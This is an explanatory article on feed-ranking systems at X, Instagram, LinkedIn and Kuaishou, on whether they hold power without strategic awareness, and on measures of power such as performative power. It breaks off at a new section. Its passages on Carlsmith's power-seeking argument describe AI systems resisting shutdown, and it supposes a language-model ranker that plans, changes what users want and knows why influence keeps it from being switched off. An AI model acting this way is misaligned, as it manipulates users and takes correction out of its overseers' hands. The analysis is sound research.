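# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems and power gained without awareness

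## How feed ranking works and what the dispute is about

A feed-ranking system, also called a recommender system or feed algorithm, is software that selects and orders the items a person sees in a feed, such as posts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X, or videos on YouTube. For each item they could show, most large ranking systems estimate how likely that person is to like, reply to, share or keep watching it, and they place the items with the best estimates near the top. These behaviours, as recorded by the platform, are collectively called engagement.

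Much writing on AI risk concerns systems that would seek power because they understand what it is good for. Ranking systems interest writers in this field because, on some accounts, they have gained great influence over attention, preferences and politics without having any internal representation of influence. Others find this description confused, since a company owns each of these systems and decides what it is for. Which view is right depends partly on how the software works.

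### One feed request

X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and its documentation (X, 2026) describes what happens when a person opens the feed. The software first fetches the person's recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, taking recent posts by followed accounts from a store in memory and searching for posts by everyone else. In that search, a trained model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, turns each post into a list of the same length, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the pool of candidates at roughly 1,500 posts per request in the version X released in March 2023, about half of them from followed accounts.

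Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has seen or written, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. For each post, it estimates the probabilities of fifteen actions by this person, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, watching its video, lingering on it, or following its author. Four of the fifteen are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. The model handles each post separately, so its predictions for one post do not depend on which others are in the pool.

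The software then combines the fifteen probabilities into a single score. It lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the list and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and checks once more for deleted posts, spam and gore.

Other platforms follow a similar sequence. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a feed that retrieves candidates from several sources, predicts each action a user might take, combines the predictions with weights, and applies some business rules to the sorted list. The actions LinkedIn counts include "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and "contribution" (a like, comment or share). *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers Meta's work on Instagram, describes a process that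 narrows the pool in stages, so that the last stage scores only a few hundred candidates.

### The scoring rule

The combining step is simple arithmetic. The platform gives each kind of response a weight, and the software computes

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability),

where the sum runs over all the responses that count. (Instagram's working formula also multiplies some groups of terms together, but the weighted sum is its core.)

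Suppose that only likes and replies count. The model predicts that a person will like post 1 with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post 2, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.05. If both weights are 1, post 1 scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and post 2 scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so post 1 comes first. If the platform then raises the reply weight to 10, post 1 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and post 2 scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so post 2 comes first even though the predictions haven't changed. Post 2 leads at any reply weight above 1.5.

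Real weights are more lopsided than this. In the 2023 code, Li and Gao found a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Here are the same two posts under each setting:

| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Score of post 1 | Score of post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 (X, 2023) | 0.185 | 0.695 |
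| 0.5 | 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Negative weights can cancel most of a post's score even when the predicted chance of a negative reaction is small. Social Media Today relays a list of weights that Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson compiled from the August 2026 code: about 20 points when a user copies a post's link, 4 for following the author, −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Post 2 in the bottom row of the table has a score of 0.27. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this person will report the post, its score falls by 0.234 to 0.036, well below post 1. The penalty applies only to that person's feed.

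A weighted sum also lets any type of response substitute for any other at a fixed rate. Under the August 2026 weights, ten expected likes add as much to a post's score as one expected reply, so a post that almost nobody will answer can still rank high if enough people will like it. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts that link to unreliable sources. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement with such posts, compared with 46 percent for posts that linked to reliable sources and drew the same total engagement. Their evidence that the scoring rule gives posts linking to unreliable sources more exposure as a result comes from a simulation of X's algorithm, because outsiders cannot run the experiment on X itself.

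### What people choose and what training fits

Li and Gao distinguish predicted probabilities from weights. Training fits the predictions, which can be checked against users' behaviour. People choose the weights based on how much they judge each reaction to be worth to the platform, and no amount of data about replies can establish that a reply deserves 13.5 points.

Platforms train the model on records of past feeds, each of which pairs a post that a person saw with what that person did next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predicted probabilities match the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. Platforms repeat this process, called retraining, because tastes and topics change. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* reports that LinkedIn first trained its existing model on three weeks of feed data and has since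 updated it with new data every day. Retraining creates a feedback loop, because yesterday's model picked the posts that people saw, and their reactions to those posts are today's training data. The data contain no record of how people would have reacted to posts they never saw.

Training can also build in preferences that no engineer wrote down. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes this complaint about X. It says earlier versions of the code openly showed certain political preferences. In the current version, any such preference would be in the trained model, which has learned from past behaviour that posts with many likes, replies and reposts are likely to interest other people too.

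Platforms often change their ranking weights, but people don't always set them directly. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes how often the weights change, and Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-known example. Chen and colleagues report that an automatic search tunes the weights at Instagram using Bayesian optimization, a method that tries out settings on live traffic, estimates from the results how the target responds, and uses the estimate to pick the next settings to try. People at Instagram choose the handful of company-wide metrics that the search optimizes, whereas in Li and Gao's description of X, people choose the weights themselves.

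New versions then have to pass an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, any difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the difference between the versions. Chen and colleagues tested every new term in the Instagram formula this way. In the set of experiments they describe most fully, each of four versions went to 3 percent of traffic. The experiments ran for twelve to seventeen days, and the comparison used one week when all of them were running.

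One of these experiments tested the effect of including in the ranking formula the predicted chance that a viewer would share a post outside Instagram. Making full use of this prediction, rather than ignoring it, raised outside shares by 59 percent and sessions (separate visits to the app) by 0.088 percent. The gain in sessions was larger than the margin of error, which was about 0.02 percentage points, and the engineers value even small gains in sessions at Instagram's scale. They care about sessions because reshuffling posts can inflate time spent and likes more easily than it can inflate return visits.

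Feed ranking does not always maximize time spent. Meta's engineers kept a ranking term based on whether people tap "See more" to ask for similar posts, because it improved a measure of interest in posts from accounts people do not follow, even though it reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118 percent.

### Engagement as a proxy

Meta says the goal of Facebook's Feed is to show people posts they find valuable. A platform cannot directly observe whether people find a post valuable, so its scoring rule uses engagement, which it can count, as a proxy.

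The predicted chance that a viewer will like a post is an imperfect measure of the viewer's response to that post. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between this prediction and how often the viewer has liked posts in the past (a value of 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). A good part of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's general habit of liking posts and has little to do with the particular post.

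What people respond to also differs from what they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values, and then rated the posts in each user's two feeds on the same scale. Posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. The researchers explain that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them, and the software counts an angry reply like any other. Stated values are also only a proxy for what people want. People may describe themselves in a survey as more high-minded than they are, and someone who answers an opponent may think the exchange worthwhile. The study shows that two plausible measures of what a person wants, engagement and stated values,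 give different results on X, so the claim that "the feed gives people what they want" is ambiguous.

Negative feedback gives platforms a partial remedy. Twitter's 2023 formula put a large weight on "not interested", and the Knight Institute's post welcomed this because it lets users tell the software what to leave out. But the post also called for more explicit and intuitive controls.

### Strategic awareness

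The vocabulary for describing power gained without awareness comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which examines the argument that advanced AI might permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith restricts the argument to systems with three properties.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when someone does them very well. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, business or military strategy, and persuasion.
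- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, and it does so by means of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models that the system uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and over the real-world environment.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system's models could be used to answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it plans. Whatever its inner workings, a system qualifies if we would always predict the same behavior from it as from one that does plan with such models.

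His examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does plan, but its models cover only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A system without strategic awareness is "awareness-free" in the sense relevant to ranking systems, whether or not it is conscious.

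These properties matter to Carlsmith because he expects a system with all three to have a reason to acquire power and to resist losing it. By power he means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, so it would help such a system with almost any objective. He thinks AI systems that do not seek power are easier to deal with. They may do a lot of harm, but the power they already have limits that harm, and they will not resist losing that power when people intervene. He also lists "predicting human responses", the core of what a ranking system does, among the tasks that do not seem to require planning or strategic awareness at current levels of performance. He leaves open what methods might emerge if developers pushed such tasks to their limits.

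### The argument at issue

If ranking systems have accumulated power without strategic awareness, then AI systems don't need strategic awareness to accumulate power. The argument for that conclusion is a reconstruction whose five premises combine claims that usually appear separately. Some of these claims are familiar from the literature, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that click-maximizing algorithms change users to make them more predictable.

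1. Ranking systems are optimizers.
2. They do not represent their influence as power.
3. They have gained large influence.
4. Optimization, and not only company decisions, produced the gain.
5. The influence is power held by the system.

Therefore, systems can accumulate power without strategic awareness.

In the first premise, an optimizer is a process that selects among options by their score on some measure. Several parts of a feed might fit that description. Sorting selects posts by predicted engagement, training selects parameters by how well they predict, and A/B tests select versions of the product by their effect on sessions or another metric. Which process is meant matters to the argument, because the software that sorts the posts does not run the A/B tests.

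The second premise is narrower than it may look. A model can represent that a certain video tends to keep a certain person watching without representing that influence over the person as worth gaining or keeping.

In the third premise, influence means a causal effect on what people attend to, want, believe or do. Power, the ability to steer other people's behaviour or circumstances, is a stronger notion, and philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether it requires aims of one's own. The fifth premise has to connect influence to power, because a person could accept the first four and conclude only that optimization produced a great deal of influence, without saying that the software holds it.

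The argument includes the fourth premise because a company can deliberately give its feed more influence, for example by making the ranked feed the default. If such decisions account for the whole gain in influence, the case provides little evidence about what optimization does by itself.

The rival view is that the companies hold the power, because they choose the targets, own the data, collect the revenue and can rewrite the software or switch it off. On this view, a ranking system is a tool that a firm uses to exercise its power, and the growth of feeds is not an example of software gaining power of its own.

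## Whether a ranking system represents its own influence

The second premise of the argument is that ranking systems do not represent their influence as power. A system can represent a lot about its effects on people without representing them as power, so testing the premise requires identifying what a given ranker represents.

Here, a system represents something if some state inside it varies with that thing and the system uses that state in further processing. For example, a weather model's number for tomorrow's rainfall represents that rainfall.

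### Four levels

Suppose a video app's ranking system scores a clip about marathon training for a user called Ines. The system might represent any of four things:

| Level | What the system represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response | How this user will respond to this item | Ines will watch the clip to the end with probability 0.3 |
| Later effect | How showing the item changes the user's later responses | If the clip appears today, Ines will watch more running videos next week |
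| Own role | That its own ranking causes such changes | Ines took up running videos because this system put them in her feed |
| Use of influence | What influence over people could be used for | A system that steers what millions of people watch could sway a vote, or make itself hard to switch off |

A ranking system comes close to strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense only if it represents what influence is for. It would also have to use that representation to plan, since having the information is not enough. An encyclopedia contains plenty of information about propaganda but does not plan.

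A ranker could accurately estimate the usual later effects of showing a clip without representing itself or its role in causing them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) explains delayed rewards with the video game Pac-Man. Eating a large power pellet earns few points at once, but it lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many. A program trained on the game will therefore give that move a high value, without needing any internal state that represents itself as the player.

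### Predicting a single response

Most large feeds rely on supervised predictors, which learn to match recorded behaviour. In the simplest case, the training target is whether the user clicked, and the time horizon is that one click. Sorting items by these predictions is myopic ranking, which maximizes the expected response to the current item or session and ignores later effects on the user. The model only needs to represent users' responses to meet its training target.

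X's ranking model, Phoenix, is a much more elaborate predictor of the same sort, although X calls it "Grok-based" after xAI's chatbot. X (2026) explains in its documentation that it took the transformer design from Grok-1, an openly released language model, and changed the inputs. Phoenix takes in lists of numbers instead of words, and looks them up by hashing (turning an ID into a short code). These lists stand for the user, the posts the user has engaged with, who wrote those posts, the actions the user took, and the "product surface", presumably the part of the app where each action happened. The documentation shows no text among the inputs. Phoenix can therefore learn that people who liked one group of posts tend to like another, without any information about what the posts say.

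Phoenix predicts whether a person will follow a post's author. Following changes what the person's feed will contain in future, but the model estimates only whether the person will tap the button. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in October 2026 that the company was developing models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Those would be new responses to predict, but each prediction would still concern one person and one post.

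A model like Phoenix might still pick up something about later effects. Its input includes a person's past actions, so it could learn that people who have liked five posts about running usually like a sixth. But this pattern does not separate people who took up running because of the feed from people who were already running and went looking for posts. Of the documented inputs, the product surface, which records where in the app an action took place, comes closest to marking the feed's own role. From it, Phoenix could learn that actions in the ranked feed are followed by different behavior than actions elsewhere in the app. Whether the deployed model has learned this is unknown. If it has, it uses the difference only to improve its estimates for the next post.

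A contextual bandit is a ranker that picks an item for a user, records the response to that item alone, and updates its estimates. Sometimes it picks an item whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn from the response. This makes it more active than a click predictor, but the standard version assumes that today's choice doesn't affect which users arrive tomorrow or what their tastes are. It therefore leaves out later effects, even if the items shown do change people.

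### Counting later responses

Long-horizon ranking drops that assumption. Its designers train it to maximize engagement summed over many future interactions, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Sparr gives the usual formula for the quantity to maximize:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

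Suppose the reward is a click, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and only today and tomorrow count. If the app shows Ines video A today, her probability of clicking is 0.10 on both days. If it shows her video B, the probability is 0.08 today but 0.20 tomorrow. A myopic ranker picks A, because 0.10 is more than 0.08. A long-horizon ranker compares 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 with 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.26 and picks B.

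Google researchers built rankers of this kind for YouTube in the late 2010s. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019) describes one that learned from logged histories to choose among millions of videos, crediting each choice with discounted future rewards as well as the immediate response. REINFORCE is a standard method that makes a choice more probable the more reward followed it. *SlateQ* (2019) deals with the problem that a screen shows several videos at once, and there are far too many possible screens to evaluate separately. It assumes that a user picks at most one video per screen, so the screen's long-term value can be calculated by multiplying each video's chance of being picked by the long-term value of that pick, then adding the results.

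These systems represent later effects in compressed form. The value of 0.26 for video B reflects the rise in clicks the day after people see it. It does not distinguish between a change in Ines's tastes, her discovery of a series she would have loved all along, and a cliffhanger, and maximizing clicks does not require that distinction. So a long-horizon ranker could learn to change what people want without an internal state that represents "changing what people want". Sparr built a simulation in which such rankers shift users' political beliefs, but he says his thesis is not meant to prove that this happens on real platforms, or even that current methods make it possible.

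### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, some companies have replaced the usual sequence of retrieving, filtering and scoring with a single model that generates recommendations roughly as a chatbot generates words. The best-documented example is OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model handled about a quarter of all requests in the main feeds of Kuaishou's two apps.

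OneRec's inputs are the user's ID, age and gender, the last 20 videos the user interacted with, 256 videos that drew strong engagement, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos from the user's whole history. Each video has three code numbers, which function like words. Kuaishou makes the codes by running the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames through a model that handles both images and language, then combining the result with data on which videos appeal to the same users. OneRec learns to predict the three codes of the next video.

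That training only teaches the model to imitate the older recommender that chose the videos in the data. Kuaishou therefore adds reinforcement learning. OneRec generates 512 videos for each of a random 1 percent of the users in the training data, and a separate network gives every video a "P-Score" that summarizes how likely the user is to watch it, like it, comment on it and so on. Training then makes videos with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. Each video's weight in this update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Three videos scoring 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have weights of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

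This calculation takes the reward for a video from a prediction made before the user has watched anything, and it uses none of the user's later behaviour, so it cannot teach OneRec how watching the video changes the person. A ranker described as using "reinforcement learning" therefore does not necessarily have a long horizon. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for shopping on Kuaishou, where the model that ranks products also supplies the reward for the model that retrieves them.

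Longer horizons enter elsewhere. During the same phase of training, Kuaishou discards the half of sessions with the shortest play time and has OneRec imitate the rest, which favours videos that appear in long sessions. The company also tracks a seven-day measure of user retention when it evaluates the system. People act on the result, but OneRec has no access to it. An earlier version, described in *OneRec* (2025), generated a whole session's list of videos at once. The survey *GR-LLMs* (2025) describes an advertising system, EGA-V2, whose reward model estimates the expected total reward from a sequence of ads.

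Engineers could revise these horizons of one video, one session or one sequence of ads. According to the OneRec report, one advantage of the system is that Kuaishou can pursue a new objective by adding it to the reward, without redesigning the rest. A company that could measure engagement over months could in principle train a similar model on it. The model would then move from representing responses to representing later effects, but the new reward alone would still not lead it to represent its own role or the uses of influence.

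### Holding information and planning with it

A thermostat has a state that varies with the room's temperature and switches the heating on and off. It has no state that represents the heating's effect on the room, because its designer accounted for that effect. A system can therefore control something reliably without representing its own influence, so the size of a feed's effect on people is no evidence about what the ranker represents.

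A harder case is a click predictor whose internal features happen to track which users are suggestible. Training could easily produce such a feature if suggestible people tend to click on whatever is popular, because identifying them would improve the predictions. The predictor would then represent information useful to a propagandist, but use it only to estimate clicks. Suppose a suggestible user is equally likely to click on two posts, one of which would change the user's vote. The predictor gives both posts the same score, whereas a system that planned to gain influence would have a reason to prefer the post that changes the vote.

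An advertiser or political campaign with access to the feature could still do harm by using it to choose targets, but the planning would then be done by the advertiser or campaign rather than the ranker. An assessment of the ranker's strategic awareness therefore has to consider how it uses its information as well as what information it has.

### What outsiders can check

A sceptic may object, with good reason, that nobody outside the companies has looked closely enough at deployed rankers to know what they represent. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had read source code, and that was for news apps. Bekavac and Mayer then worked through the roughly 615,000 lines of code in X's 2025 release, tracing each decision back from the finished feed to whatever produced it. They hit 13 dead ends, where the running code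 depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The parts that decide how X filters and ranks posts were among the least open to inspection. For example, the code shows that Grok's annotations reach each post but not how Grok produces them.

X's May 2026 release included a small pre-trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. Before the larger release in August, X gave outside researchers early access, and they trained and ran the scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Researchers could now search such a copy for features that track suggestible users, but a copy trained on other data may have learned different features from the model that serves X's users.

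The objection is strongest against claims about the lower levels. Reading the code cannot rule out that Phoenix has learned something about later effects, because learned features are stored in the trained parameters. The objection is much weaker against the claim that Phoenix has no representation of what influence is for. A model can learn only what leaves some trace in its data, and records of which account liked which post contain very little about elections, companies or shutdown.

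The training target is another reason for doubt. If a predictor came to inflate its estimates for posts that would increase the feed's influence over people, those estimates would be wrong more often, and retraining would tend to correct them. Retraining would not correct a prediction that came true because the feed acted on it, but that can happen without any plan. These arguments make strategic awareness in an ID-based click predictor very unlikely. They assume that the published inputs and targets are the ones in use, which outsiders cannot confirm, as Bekavac and Mayer point out.

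### Language models in the feed

The argument from missing data is weaker for language models, which are trained on huge amounts of human writing, including histories of propaganda, marketing textbooks and discussions of recommender systems. A capable model can explain how a newspaper owner might swing an election, and why a ranker that wanted influence should avoid being switched off. If a platform uses such a model to score posts, information at all four levels is present somewhere in the ranking system.

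Platforms have begun to use large language models, though mostly for narrow jobs. Alongside Phoenix, X published Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and detects spam and rule violations. In October 2026, Meta announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* that Facebook users could type what they want to see more or less of, and that large language models would help its ranking systems respond within the same session. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

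Suppose a model that can explain propaganda is given one post and one user's history, and returns the probability that the user will reply. Its knowledge of propaganda may well affect the answer, for example by raising the estimate when the user is frightened and the post blames a scapegoat. The model uses what it has learned about influence to predict a response, but it makes no choices based on what it could gain from influence, since other software sorts the posts and the model carries nothing over to the next request. It therefore lacks strategic awareness by Carlsmith's definition.

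The description "awareness-free" is still less secure for a language model used as a scorer than for Phoenix. Phoenix, on its published design, lacks the knowledge that strategic awareness would require. The language model has that knowledge, but it stays awareness-free because the platform asks it for one score per request, gives it no memory between requests, and doesn't reward it for what the user does later. A platform could instead let the model choose a whole week's videos, keep notes on each user, reason in words before choosing, and learn from how long people stay on the app. That model could plan, and it would already contain an account of what influence is useful for. Researchers would have to test whether it used that account, and with prompts and parameters kept private, as Bekavac and Mayer found for Grok, they would need the platform's cooperation.

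## Influence, power and how to measure them

A click predictor can change what people do without any representation of what influence is for. The argument at issue needs more than that, because its third premise is that ranking systems have gained large influence and its fifth is that this influence is power held by the system. The fifth premise doesn't follow from the third, since a storm that keeps a whole city indoors has large influence but holds no power.

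### Influence

Influence is a causal effect, so measuring it means comparing what people do with what they would have done otherwise. The result depends on which alternative is used for the comparison. Suppose Ines watches 40 minutes of running videos a week on a video app. If the app showed her the same pool of videos in random order, she would watch 25 minutes. If the app did not exist, she would watch 5 minutes somewhere else. The ranking therefore adds 15 minutes to her weekly viewing, and the app as a whole adds 35. The third premise is about ranking, so the 35-minute figure is the wrong evidence for it.

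Influence in this sense requires no aims. Whether power does depends on the account of power.

### Getting people to do what they otherwise would not

Political scientists commonly start discussions of power from Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), which says that one actor, A, has power over another, B, to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right, they all comply, but he has no power over them because they would keep right anyway. A police officer who makes traffic turn at a junction where it usually goes straight does have power over the drivers.

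Dahl measures the amount of power as

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely recommends it and the chance stays at 1 percent, M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 percent, M is 0.98.

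Dahl doubted that all power could be measured on one scale. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary, because the two cases differ in the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Comparing a feed that slightly changes what a billion people watch with a cult leader who controls every hour of fifty people's lives raises the same difficulty.

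Dahl's formula has no term for intention. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead, the father's power, M, is negative, whatever he wanted. A ranking system could have power by the formula alone, but Dahl limited his account to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments, partly to keep the task manageable. He granted that ordinary speech also applies "power" to relations with things.

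Scholars disagree about whether Dahl's definition requires a purpose. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that it does, because "getting" someone to do something normally implies intent. The sociologist Steven Lukes thinks it covers accidental influence and is therefore too broad. From 1976, Dahl's textbook defined influence in terms of A's preferences leading to a change in B's behaviour. Under that definition, a president influences senators who drop a bill because they expect the president to dislike it, even if the president does nothing. The definition requires A to have preferences, so a ranking system could qualify only if something about it, perhaps its training target, counts as a preference.

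### Shaping what people want

Critics of Dahl described less visible kinds of power. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people can exercise power by keeping an issue off the agenda. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes added a third dimension of power, shaping what people want so that they comply willingly. A feed could work in either way. Users cannot respond to a post that the feed never shows them, and a user whose tastes the feed has changed will feel that they are getting what they want.

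Influence that shapes what people want is hard to detect because nobody resists it. An observer has to find out what the person would have wanted without that influence, which is the comparison Dahl's definition calls for. Baldwin argues that the definition covered all three dimensions of power from the start, and reports that Lukes has conceded this about Dahl's 1957 article. Lukes's contribution is therefore best understood as pointing out a kind of effect that studies of visible decisions miss.

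Lukes also tied power to interests. In 1974 he held that power is by definition bad for the people subject to it. He withdrew this claim in 2005, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. According to Baldwin, however, Lukes still required that power benefit whoever holds it. Baldwin objects that parents sometimes bankrupt themselves to send their children to college, and that Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did not serve Japan's interests. He thinks researchers should find out case by case whether power benefits its holder.

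If Lukes's requirement is right, only something with interests can hold power. A company has an interest in revenue, but it is hard to say what would be good or bad for a click predictor. Having interests is different from having aims, since people often benefit from arrangements they never sought. Lukes's account therefore seems to allow unintended power, although his complaint about accidental influence suggests that he would not count every accidental benefit as power.

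### The ability to achieve many ends

Carlsmith instead treats power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. This notion concerns what an agent could bring about, and other people matter mainly because they can help or hinder the agent. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* presents a related idea alongside Dahl's, that power is the ability to restrict outcomes. Someone who cannot narrow the range of possible outcomes has no control over the future.

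A person who inherits a fortune has this kind of power before deciding what to do with it, so the account doesn't require the holder to have any particular aim. The holder must be able to adopt various aims and use their resources to pursue them. X meets this condition because it sets the ranking weights and could choose them to promote a cause or a product. X's ranking model, Phoenix, cannot redirect the feed to another purpose, so it doesn't meet the condition. On this account, a ranker built for one target could have enormous influence without having any power.

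### Performative power

Computer scientists have turned the comparison behind Dahl's definition into something that researchers can measure on a platform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as how much it could change a population's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f in F of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as switching to another ranking model, and n is the number of users. For each user u, z(u) is the data as things stand, such as minutes watched, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The formula finds the average change across users for each action and takes the largest. (Strictly, it uses a supremum, which is the same as the maximum when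 the list of actions is finite.)

Suppose four users watch a certain genre on a video app, and the firm could switch to either of two other rankings:

| User | Minutes now | Minutes under ranking A | Minutes under ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 27 | 42 |
| Average change | – | 2.5 | 7 |

Ranking A changes viewing by 2, 0, 5 and 3 minutes, an average of 2.5 minutes. Ranking B changes it by 0, 6, 10 and 12 minutes, an average of 7 minutes. Over these two actions, the firm's performative power is 7 minutes, and it has that power even if it never switches.

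The measure ignores the direction of change. Under ranking A, total viewing rises from 60 minutes to 64, a net gain of 1 minute per user. The average absolute change is 2.5 minutes, because user 4's loss counts as much as the others' gains. The result also depends on which actions are on the list. If the firm could remove the genre, everyone's viewing would fall to zero, and the firm's performative power would be 15 minutes.

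Researchers also have to choose the population and the outcome. They could study how many minutes viewers watch, or how far video makers change their work to suit the ranking. Fixing these choices in advance produces a single number, but this avoids Dahl's problem of comparison only between cases where the choices match. Hardt and colleagues keep power separate from harm. A firm that could shift people's viewing by 7 minutes toward cookery lessons has as much performative power as one that could shift it by 7 minutes toward extremist videos.

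The measure matters commercially because a firm with little performative power can do little better than predict people as they are, while a firm with a lot of it may profit from changing them.

### Estimating it from display position

Nobody can try every possible algorithm, but the effect of any single action is a lower bound on the maximum effect. Hardt and colleagues use the simplest action available to a ranking system, swapping the top two items. A small change to the scores can do this for every user at once. The average effect of the swap on whether people click the item that used to be first is therefore a lower bound on performative power.

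They apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, which found that an ad gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first slot than in the second. That is only about five extra clicks per thousand showings, but it is a 21 percent increase over the second slot's average rate of 0.02326.

Adding up the swaps this way assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks. The assumption is reasonable for search ads over a short period, because people rarely see each other's searches. It is less plausible for a social feed, where a user who sees a post may repost it to thousands of others. A test on a few users could therefore give a misleading estimate of the effect of changing everyone's feed.

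Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a direct experiment on search engines. They were interested in the European Commission's decision to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They built a browser extension that could alter a results page before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid ads and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google.

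Google's top result normally received 43 percent of clicks. When a browser extension moved it down one place, it received 24 percent. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Relevance still mattered, however, because the result Google ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension put it there.

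The top result lost the most clicks, 66 percent, when it dropped one place on a page with ads and shopping boxes. This figure covers only searches where a shopping box would normally appear, 3.2 percent of the total, so it rests on far less data than the others. The volunteers may also not be typical, because the researchers had contacted them personally. But the Commission's case file reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places, which suggests that the basic result does not depend on this group.

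A large effect on a page becomes a large effect on a business only if much of the business's traffic passes through that page. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, 70 percent of them while it ranks in the top two results. They put the loss at 66 percent when the site ranks first and assume it is a fifth smaller when the site ranks second. Using the smaller loss for both positions, they estimate that Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the site's referrals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) conclude in *Performative Prediction* that performative power is large only when a firm has both wide reach and strong control over what people do on its pages.

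These results support the third premise for one kind of influence, the immediate effect of order on clicks. They provide no evidence that ranking changes what people believe or want.

### Competition and outside options

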